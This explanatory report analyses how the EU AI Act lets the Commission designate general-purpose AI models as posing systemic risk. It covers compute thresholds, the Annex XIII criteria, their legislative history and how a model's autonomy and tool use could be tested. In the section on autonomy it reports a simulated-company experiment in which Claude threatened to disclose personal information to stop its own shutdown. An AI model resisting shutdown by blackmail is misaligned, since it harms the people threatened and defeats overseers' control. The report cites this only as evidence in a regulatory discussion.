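# How the EU can designate AI models as posing systemic risk without relying on training compute: the Annex XIII criteria

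## How does the EU AI Act decide which AI models pose systemic risk?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Much of it covers particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or law enforcement, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different products run. The Act places extra safety duties on providers of a smaller class of these models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models"). A provider is a company or other body, based in Europe or elsewhere, that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

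Most models are classed as posing systemic risk because of the amount of computation used to train them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate an individual model based on the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include factors that training computation doesn't measure, such as the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports its enforcement work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

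### AI models and AI systems

An AI model is a large set of trained numerical parameters that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the complete product built around a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and the GPT model within it produces its answers. Under *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, models are essential components of systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The rules for models continue to apply after a company has built the model into a system.

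AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions as well as producing text. The European Commission treats a typical agent as a system that contains at least one general-purpose AI model, because an agent usually has some form of interface. However, the Act applies the systemic-risk classification to models, and much of what makes an agent act independently lies in its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. In the Act's list of definitions, the word "autonomy" occurs only in the definition of an AI system, whereas Annex XIII applies it to a model. The Commission does not see this as an obstacle, and its guidance on agents treats a model's autonomy or tool use as potentially decisive for designation.

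### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Only a general-purpose AI model can be classed as posing systemic risk. Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

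These words include no figure that a company can check its model against. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical test, measured in floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 of these operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data.

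The test is only indicative, and a model's actual abilities can override it. A model trained on a broad range of text using 10^24 operations is probably general-purpose, but one trained with the same number of operations that can only transcribe speech or only forecast the weather is not. In exceptional cases, a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can qualify if it is competent at enough different tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

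The EU therefore cannot designate a narrow model as posing systemic risk, however dangerous it is. Another rule would have to cover a system that could only design toxins.

### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative to other models. The European Commission also reads it that way and expects the required level to change as models improve. A model could therefore have high-impact capabilities when its provider releases it and lose that status later, even if the model itself does not change.

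Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks that are "specific to" such capabilities in general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model to their customers. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

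The definition fits awkwardly with the power to designate. If systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, a less capable model should not pose it. But according to the same questions and answers, some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through reach, scalability or scaffolding. The Act leaves room for this view because it allows designation for an equivalent "impact" as well as for equivalent capabilities.

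### The ways into the class

Article 51 sets two alternative conditions for classifying an AI model as posing systemic risk, and attaches a presumption to the first. The first condition, in Article 51(1)(a), is that the model has high-impact capabilities, as judged by suitable technical tools and methods, including indicators and benchmarks (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page). This condition applies without any decision by the Commission, so the provider owes the extra duties as soon as the model has such capabilities.

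A provider can rarely be sure how its model compares with its rivals', and the Act names no benchmark for deciding this. Article 51(2) offers a simpler test by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This compute threshold is a hundred times the Commission's indicative figure for a general-purpose model, and most candidates for designation will fall between the two figures.

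The remaining route is designation by the Commission under Article 51(1)(b), either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel. The Commission must conclude, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). The provider of a designated model has the extra duties only once the Commission informs it of the decision.

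The Act is not entirely clear about what a model must be equivalent to. Article 51 refers back to high-impact capabilities, and so to the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page instead uses the capabilities or impact "captured by the set threshold", which suggests a comparison with models trained using just over 10^25 operations. The two standards may have been much the same when the Act was new, but they diverge as the best models improve and the threshold stays fixed, and the recital's is easier for a smaller model to meet. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles, so a provider contesting a designation would have reason to insist on the stricter standard in Article 51.

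The Commission can also designate a model with high-impact capabilities that its provider should have reported but did not. That decision enforces the first condition and does not depend on Annex XIII.

### How the compute threshold works

For a language model, engineers commonly estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

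Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model reads the text, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

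The legal count is cumulative and wider than this formula. Under recital 111, it includes all computation used to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, including generating synthetic training data and later fine-tuning. The guidelines also treat everything the provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, so the provider has to keep counting after its first estimate. Computation used to answer users is not training and does not count towards the total, and neither does scaffolding. A model can therefore become considerably more useful and more autonomous while its training compute stays the same.

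Lawmakers described training compute in the Act's recitals as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Its main merit is that a provider can know the figure early, because it has to reserve computing resources before a large training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it, which may be well before training ends.

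With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. The provider must prove this, and can submit benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its own safety measures, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, although the Commission may designate it later under Annex XIII.

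Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a binding measure that changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The training-compute threshold in the July 2026 text was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

### What classification changes for a provider

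Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

When a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider takes on four additional duties, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity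 for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article leaves the details open. Until a harmonised European standard is available, providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that turns the duties into specific measures. A provider that follows neither the code nor such a standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an official answer on the start of enforcement. A company whose model is newly designated would have an obvious starting point in the code, but would still need to carry out evaluations and risk assessments that it previously had no legal duty to perform.

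### When the rules apply

The duties for general-purpose AI models, with and without systemic risk, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rules described in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties with fines or orders, and the AI Office relied on technical discussions with the companies. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement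 Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, as the lawyer Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change Articles 51 to 55, Annex XIII, or the definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk.

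## What do the seven criteria in Annex XIII say, and how much does each count?

Annex XIII consists of one introductory sentence and seven criteria for designation, lettered (a) to (g). The annex does not rank or weight the criteria, and it contains only one number. The Digital Omnibus did not change any of the seven, according to a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

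### The seven criteria

The table summarises the seven criteria. Its last column draws on Annex XI, which lists the technical information that providers of general-purpose models must record, although some open-source providers are exempt.

| Point | What the Commission must consider | Must providers already record it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Yes |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Yes |
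| (c) | Training compute, or a combination of proxies such as cost, time and energy | Yes, apart from cost |
| (d) | Types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences | Yes |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Only for systemic-risk models |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach, presumed from 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No |
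| (g) | Number of registered end-users | No |

Points (a) to (c) measure what goes into training. They overlap heavily, because anyone who knows a language model's parameters and training tokens can estimate its training compute from the standard formula. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, write that only one of the criteria is connected to compute. Only point (c) mentions computation, so their claim is true of the wording, but it understates how much of the list depends on the scale of training.

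The overlap is incomplete because point (b) covers the quality of the data as well as its size, and quality does not appear in the formula. Kutterer (2024) noted in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, so a low parameter count is weak evidence that a model is harmless. The proxies in point (c) help when a provider has not disclosed its training compute. However, the annex specifies "a combination" of them, so an estimate of the electricity bill alone would not fit the wording.

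The Commission therefore has to consider compute when it designates a model. If training the model took 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold, the Commission has to explain why other evidence outweighs that figure.

Point (d) concerns modalities, the kinds of data that a model accepts and produces, such as text, images or sound. The Commission must consider the "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each modality. It could then compare a video model with other video models, which may need less training compute than the largest language models. However, Article 51(2) sets one compute figure for every modality, so the Commission would have to find or develop the separate thresholds itself. The annex gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input or output. A model that works with DNA or protein sequences may deserve attention even if it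 is fairly small, as long as it is general enough to count as a general-purpose model.

Point (e) treats autonomy, adaptability, scalability and tool access as matters for the Commission to consider within "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", not as separate criteria. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu connects them to that phrase loosely, with the words "including considering". Recital 111, by contrast, lists autonomy, scalability and tools alongside the data set and the number of users, as if each were a separate criterion. The annex is the binding text, and its structure favours basing a decision on test results rather than on how a company describes its product. Tool access is a partial exception, because the Commission doesn't need a benchmark to establish which tools a model can use.

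Legislators could have said more about autonomy in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026. The published text introduces the term "Agentic AI", but only in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the organisations that assess high-risk AI systems.

Points (f) and (g) concern use. Under point (f), a model with at least 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market, but the Commission still has to decide whether it poses systemic risk. Point (g) gives no figure.

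The table also shows that providers already have to record most of what points (a) to (d) cover. They have to document evaluation results only once their model is in the systemic-risk class, and Annex XI does not require user numbers. The Commission can therefore most easily get evidence for the criteria that are least informative about a model's behaviour, and has to request most of the evidence for (e), (f) and (g) or gather it itself.

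### Where the list came from

The list took shape in late 2023, in the last weeks of the negotiations on the Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament had voted for duties on all foundation models (then the usual term for large general models), regardless of their risk category (Taylor Wessing, 2023). The Council, which represents the national governments, had concentrated on high-risk uses. Neither position included a special class for the most powerful models.

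User numbers entered the debate in October. On 17 October, Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, circulated a paper with possible compromises on powerful models, Euractiv reported. According to Techzine's *AI Act takes shape*, the tiered plan under discussion would have put extra duties on any general-purpose system with 10,000 professional customers or 45 million end users. The numbers were not binding, and the EU could still have named other systems. Gulf News likened the plan to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, which reserves its strictest rules for the largest services and also uses the figure of 45 million users.

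In a lobbying paper from that autumn, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google recommended rejecting the whole tier for "general purpose systems at scale". It also warned that the proposed thresholds might not be the best proxies for risk in such a young field.

Kutterer traces the idea of a compute threshold, by contrast, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and the suggestion of an exact figure to a prominent July 2023 paper, which gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple rule. The idea reached the EU negotiators late, and they discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. This 100,000-fold range suggests that they had no settled view of which models they wanted to cover.

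A tiered approach seemed close to agreement after a negotiating session on 24 October, but support then weakened. By the start of December, Stanford CRFM (2023) described a three-way split. Parliament wanted binding requirements, the Commission and the Spanish presidency wanted two tiers, and France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. The French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the burden of compliance. Meanwhile, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, had circulated their own first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models, according to Euractiv.

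The clearest record of how the annex developed is a compromise text that the Spanish presidency sent to the governments' ambassadors on 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It contained three separate routes into the systemic-risk class:

- high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^26 operations of training compute;
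- a significant impact on the internal market due to reach, presumed from 10,000 registered business users;
- a decision by the AI Office that a model had "capabilities or impact equivalent to those of points a) and b)".

The third route had an annex with only three criteria: the number of parameters or the quality or size of the data set, the known or estimated cost of training, and performance benchmarks. The annex did not mention autonomy, tools, adaptability or modalities. It also left out user numbers, because a separate route covered reach.

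Three days later, when the ambassadors were due to discuss the text, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The negotiators nevertheless reached a political agreement with Parliament on 8 December, which changed the November text considerably. The compute threshold fell to 10^25, so more models would enter the class automatically. The separate route for reach disappeared, and its threshold of 10,000 business users moved to point (f) of the annex. Providers that pass this figure no longer have to notify the Commission within two weeks, as the November text would have required, and passing it has consequences only if the Commission acts.

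The negotiators also expanded the annex from three criteria to seven. They made training cost a proxy for compute in point (c) and expanded performance benchmarks into the long point (e), which mentions autonomy and tools. It is unclear who proposed mentioning these, and early accounts of the deal gave them little prominence. Fortune (2023) mentioned the size of the data set, business users and end-users, and Kutterer added parameters, modality and capability assessments.

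Negotiators had good reason to want a second route besides the compute threshold. Fortune reported that experts at the time believed only OpenAI's GPT-4 would automatically meet the threshold, so the Commission would have had to designate any other model it wanted to cover. Kutterer also expected the threshold to become less useful as developers learned to build stronger models with less computation, and saw the other criteria as a fallback for the Commission.

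*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why the two methods belong at different stages. It argues that a first filter must be inexpensive and usable early. Regulators can estimate compute before training begins, but they cannot test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. Compute is a crude proxy for risk, however, so the paper suggests combining it with capability evaluations to identify the most capable models and with user numbers to identify the most widely used. Annex XIII includes both, but unlike the compute threshold, they take effect only through an individual decision.

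### How much each criterion counts

Article 51 requires the Commission to make its decision "having regard to" the criteria in Annex XIII, and the annex says the Commission "shall take into account" all of them. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the rules on procedure, states in paragraph 4 that the Commission may designate a model "on the basis of" the criteria. None of these phrases requires a model to meet a certain number of criteria, and the annex states what meeting a criterion would involve for only one of the seven.

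The most natural reading is that the Commission must examine every criterion but may decide how much weight each deserves in a given case. It can designate a model even if it finds some criteria irrelevant or finds that they count against designation. Recital 111 supports this reading because it calls for an "overall assessment". The word "may" in Article 52 also allows the Commission not to designate a model even if every criterion favours designation.

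The list is probably closed, meaning that the Commission cannot consider other criteria. Lawmakers often write "in particular" or "among others" when they want to let an authority consider further matters, and Annex XIII contains neither phrase. The Commission also has a separate power to update the criteria by delegated act, which it would hardly need if it could add new ones case by case. A closed list may exclude some plausible reasons to worry about a model. Hacker and colleagues, for example, warn that the Act may leave out smaller AI systems deeply integrated into critical infrastructure, and Annex XIII does not mention where customers use a model. The Commission could try to treat use in hospitals or power grids as market impact under point (f), but that point covers only impact "due to its reach".

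It is less clear whether a single criterion could justify a designation. The Act sets no minimum, which suggests that it could. So does the word "or" between capabilities and impact, since a model with a very large impact need not also have exceptional capabilities. But the Act refers to criteria in the plural throughout, and an overall assessment implies more than checking one figure. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Act allows the Commission to consider reach, but cautiously describe it as "one criterion amongst others".

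The best reading is that one criterion can be decisive, but the Commission must still consider the other six. A decision that cited only a model's 12,000 business users would be open to challenge, because the Commission would have ignored the other criteria. The decision would be much easier to defend if the Commission went through all seven, acknowledged that the model was of moderate size, and explained why its reach was decisive.

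The criteria also differ in how much they can support a case for designation. For a model below the compute threshold, points (a) to (c) will usually weigh against designation, because they show that its training was smaller than that of the models the Act catches automatically. They help the Commission mainly when a model falls just short of the threshold or its data are exceptionally good. The case for designation has to come from points (d) to (g). Evaluations under point (e) are the natural evidence of equivalent capabilities, and point (d) provides the right comparison for a specialised modality. Points (f) and (g) are the natural evidence of equivalent impact.

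### What "equivalent" means

A finding on the criteria is only a step towards the legal conclusion that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)" of Article 51(1). Both halves of this phrase cause difficulty.

Designating a model based on its capabilities may duplicate the automatic route. If "equivalent" means equal, any model with equivalent capabilities already matches the most advanced models, and so belongs to the class without a designation. The Commission's decision would then settle doubts about a model's status without adding models to the class.

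The phrase adds something if equivalence is a looser standard than matching. For example, a model might trail the leading models in general knowledge but perform as well on long software tasks, and the Commission could regard its overall capabilities as equivalent. The phrase would also add something under recital 111's comparison with models just above the compute threshold, which are easier to match than the leading models.

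A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to compare a model with the most advanced ones. It takes models' scores on a diverse set of existing benchmarks and applies principal components analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related measurements to a few underlying ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few values can summarise most of the differences between them. The Commission could use these values to see how far a candidate is behind the leading models. This method suits judging whether a model is among the most advanced in general, but it could easily miss a model with an unusual profile, such as one that is mediocre at most tasks but highly autonomous. Designation may be most useful for such a model.

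Article 51(1)(a) mentions only capabilities, so it sets out no impact to which another could be equivalent. The word "impact" is probably left over from an earlier draft. In the November 2023 text, the decision route referred back to both capabilities and reach, so "capabilities or impact" made sense. The negotiators then removed the separate condition on reach and changed the cross-reference to point (a) alone, but kept the word "impact". Recital 111 still follows the older scheme, under which a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

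Both sides in a dispute could cite this history. A provider could argue that the legislators deliberately rejected reach as a sufficient condition and that the Commission should not restore it through a designation. The Commission could reply that the legislators moved reach into the annex but kept "or an impact" in the article, and must have meant those words to have some effect. The Commission's argument is stronger, because the provider's reading would leave three words of a binding article with no function. The Commission explains that this route is meant to capture models "with an impact equivalent to the most advanced models". That explanation supplies the missing comparison, but not a way to measure impact or a threshold for how much is enough.

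### Whether the Commission must also prove systemic risk

Article 51 sets out when a model belongs to the class, and Article 3(65) separately defines systemic risk. On the simplest reading, a model that meets a condition in Article 51 is in the class, and the Commission need not prove anything further. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Otherwise, they reason, any model among the most advanced would be in the class, even if near-perfect safeguards meant that it posed no such risk.

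Parts of Article 52 support them. A provider whose model meets the capability condition may still argue that it "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks", which would make little sense if capability and risk were the same thing. The article also describes designation as a decision that a model is "presenting systemic risk".

Other provisions support the opposite reading. Under Article 51, a model "shall be classified" if it meets any of the conditions. Recital 111 states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which makes risk a consequence of capability rather than a further element to prove. The Council of the European Union's November text was more explicit. It defined a systemic-risk model as one with high-impact capabilities whose outputs might be unknown at release and "may therefore raise systemic risks". When a designated provider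 asks the Commission to reconsider, the Commission judges whether the model still presents systemic risks "on the basis of the criteria set out in Annex XIII". The criteria themselves therefore appear to be the test of risk. The example of near-perfect safeguards is also weak in practice, because the Commission does not accept a provider's safety measures as a reason to leave a model out of the class.

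The text therefore favours the view that the Commission need not prove systemic risk separately. The disagreement matters most for models designated because of their impact. Hacker and colleagues consider several meanings of a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities and reluctantly conclude that the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. The Commission's 2025 guidelines similarly describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. Political bias in a widely used chatbot would probably fail this test, because an older model can be just as biased as a new one. If the Commission had to prove systemic risk in this sense for every designation, it could hardly ever designate a model below the state of the art, however many people used it, and the words "or an impact" would again have almost no effect.

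Hacker and colleagues regard that outcome as a fault in the Act. They call it a conceptual error to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models, since less advanced ones can also cause serious, large-scale harm. They propose that lawmakers define systemic risk without reference to the state of the art, and then state separately which models should carry the extra duties. Until then, a careful Commission would explain the risk in any designation decision, even if it believed the criteria alone were enough.

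## How could a model's autonomy, adaptability, scalability and tool access be judged?

Point (e) of Annex XIII directs the Commission to consider evaluations of a model's capabilities, including the number of tasks it can do without additional training, its adaptability, its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can access. The Act defines none of these. Each has more than one reasonable meaning, and a model can do well under one and badly under another, so the Commission has to decide what a term means before it can choose a test.

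### What each term could mean

The number of tasks depends on how finely the Commission divides them. Translation between twenty languages could count as one task or as several hundred. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, avoid this problem by testing broad mental abilities. Their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, selects four abilities from 14 drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The framework is meant for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but the Commission could use the same abilities to compare a candidate for designation with the leading models.

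The annex refers to a model's adaptability "to learn new, distinct tasks". A language model can learn a task from instructions and examples in its prompt, without changes to its parameters. A developer can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on examples of the task. Point (e) separately mentions tasks done without additional training, so adaptability probably covers at least some fine-tuning; otherwise the two phrases would largely overlap. Fine-tuning matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can do it. An evaluator could measure both forms of learning by giving the model an unfamiliar task and recording how fast its results improve with ten, a hundred or a thousand examples.

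Autonomy can mean the freedom that an operator gives a model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need human confirmation for every action to agents that carry out many steps without any. A user can often change this setting in seconds, so it reveals little about the model. Autonomy can also mean how long and complicated a task the model can finish correctly without help.

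"Autonomy" could even cover a model's conduct, if it takes steps that nobody authorised. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to emails in a simulated company. The emails revealed that managers planned to shut the model down, and Claude threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

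Ability fits the annex best of these readings, because point (e) lists autonomy among evaluations of capabilities. Unauthorised conduct is a tendency, and a very capable model may rarely act that way. The Commission could still cite such conduct when explaining why a model's abilities create a risk.

Scalability is the vaguest of the five. It may refer to how much a model improves when it uses more computation to answer, for example by reasoning longer or trying repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a program can check each answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller, but a single-attempt test can still understate what a determined user could achieve with the model.

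Scalability may also refer to running many copies of a model at once, which depends on how much hardware each copy needs and whether the copies can divide up work. Or it may refer to how cheaply and quickly companies can build the model into their products. This ease of deployment overlaps with the annex's separate criteria on users, so it adds less than the other two readings. The number of copies is unusual among the criteria because a small model may score higher on it than a large one. A low parameter count normally weighs against designation, but it also makes it cheaper to run ten thousand copies in parallel.

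"The tools it has access to" could mean the tools the provider supplies, such as web search, or the tools the model has learned to operate. It could also mean any tool a customer might connect, but that reading sets almost no limit, since developers can link a model to most software. The type of tool matters more than the number, because a payment service or a command line lets a model change something outside the conversation, while a search engine gives it information.

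### Where the model ends and the agent begins

The main difficulty with point (e) is that the Act classifies models, but tools and much of a model's autonomy come from scaffolding, the software built around the model. The law offers little help with this. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for definitions of "AI model" and "AI system", and found the boundary between them persistently unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those parameters), and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system.

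On that definition, systems have access to tools but models do not, so the annex's phrase makes sense only if the Commission looks beyond the model itself. Vanschoren (2025) cites a draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre. Unlike the annex, the draft listed tool access and scalability among "contextual factors", together with release strategies and human oversight.

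The boundary between a model and the application built on it has already affected who is held responsible in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model's developer because the application's own components had elicited the behaviour. A provider facing designation because of scaffolding that other companies wrote could make a similar argument.

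EU law also regulates a model separately from an agent built on it. Nannini and colleagues explain that when one company builds an agent on another company's model, each has its own responsible provider. The European Commission likewise states in its general questions and answers on these models that the model rules apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use.

The same document nevertheless accepts scaffolding as a source of systemic risk, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says autonomy and tool use could decide whether a model is designated. That page describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and neither document explains whose scaffolding counts.

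One way to reconcile these positions is to separate a model's skills from the tools it can use. Developers can train a model to plan, choose a suitable tool, write a correct command and notice when a step has failed. The model's parameters store these skills, so they belong to the model on any definition. Other software provides the tools, such as a browser, a command line or a memory store. A model with poor skills gains little from good tools, but even a skilled model needs tools to do more than describe what it would do.

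Evaluators cannot remove all the software around a model. Burden and colleagues call a language model without an interface an "inert matrix", since nobody can give it instructions. They also show how much the choice of software can change a result. Web search gives a model information it otherwise lacks, and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. They advise policymakers to decide which components a model may use during an assessment, but don't say which ones to allow.

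Model providers can control only some of this. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues in the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that providers bear particular responsibility for agents because of their expertise and resources. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that some risks are best handled at the model level, but add that a provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent design, tools and surroundings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bank that uses the same model in Frankfurt and London, where the risks differ. The developer has no duty to predict that difference and probably could not do so.

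This objection is stronger against holding providers responsible for every agent than against designation. To designate a model, the Commission only has to show what the model can do in realistic conditions, and a few well-chosen set-ups may be enough.

### Which scaffolding to use in a test

The Commission could test the model as shipped, with its provider's own agent software, or with the best scaffolding available.

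Testing the model as shipped stays closest to the Act's wording, and the result is easy to reproduce and does not depend on anyone else's work. But it would understate the abilities of most models that people use as agents, and it would treat similar models differently according to how they reach the market. A model sold as a finished coding agent would be tested with its tools, while a similar model published only as weights would be tested without any, even though customers may add the same tools within a day. A provider could also lower its model's apparent autonomy by selling the agent software separately.

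The provider's own agent software is a better guide to what customers receive. It gives the phrase "the tools it has access to" a natural meaning, and the provider can hardly call that use of its model unforeseeable. The provider's product documentation would also list most of the tools. However, the result depends on the quality of the software as well as the model. Suppose a candidate completes 30% of a set of tasks in simple scaffolding and 60% in its provider's agent, while a leading model completes 62% in the simple scaffolding. Comparing 60% with 62% makes the models look nearly equal, even though the leading model completes about twice as many tasks in the same scaffolding and would probably also do better with better software.

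Testing a model with the best available scaffolding shows what a capable user could achieve with it. This suits the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes reasonably foreseeable harm. It also matches the Code of Practice, under which providers of models already classified as posing systemic risk are expected to draw out a model's abilities during evaluation, including by combining it with tools or scaffolding, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. However, the best scaffolding changes constantly, so a model could qualify for designation because someone unconnected to its provider published better scaffolding. How far a provider must consider such uses is unsettled even for models already classified. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* lists the meaning of "foreseeable" integration among the questions on which the AI Office most urgently needs to give guidance.

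The Commission would do best to test a model in two set-ups. To show that the model's capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, it should run all of them in the same simple scaffolding, so that any difference in results comes from the models. To show the model's likely impact, it should use the provider's own agent software or, if the model was released without any, scaffolding that customers already use widely. If the model performed strongly in both tests, its provider would struggle to argue that it is merely a component of someone else's agent.

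### A capability score from benchmark results

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for measuring capabilities under the Act. It is one of six outside studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, after nine months of work with the AI Office. It uses the principal components method mentioned earlier to give a model a single score, which the regulator would compare with the score of a chosen reference model. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position. It addresses the definition of high-impact capabilities, not Annex XIII, but the Commission could use the score as evidence under point (e).

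The method starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in an example with 33 models and four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, which contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten possible answers each;
- GPQA-diamond, which contains science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems;
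- HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

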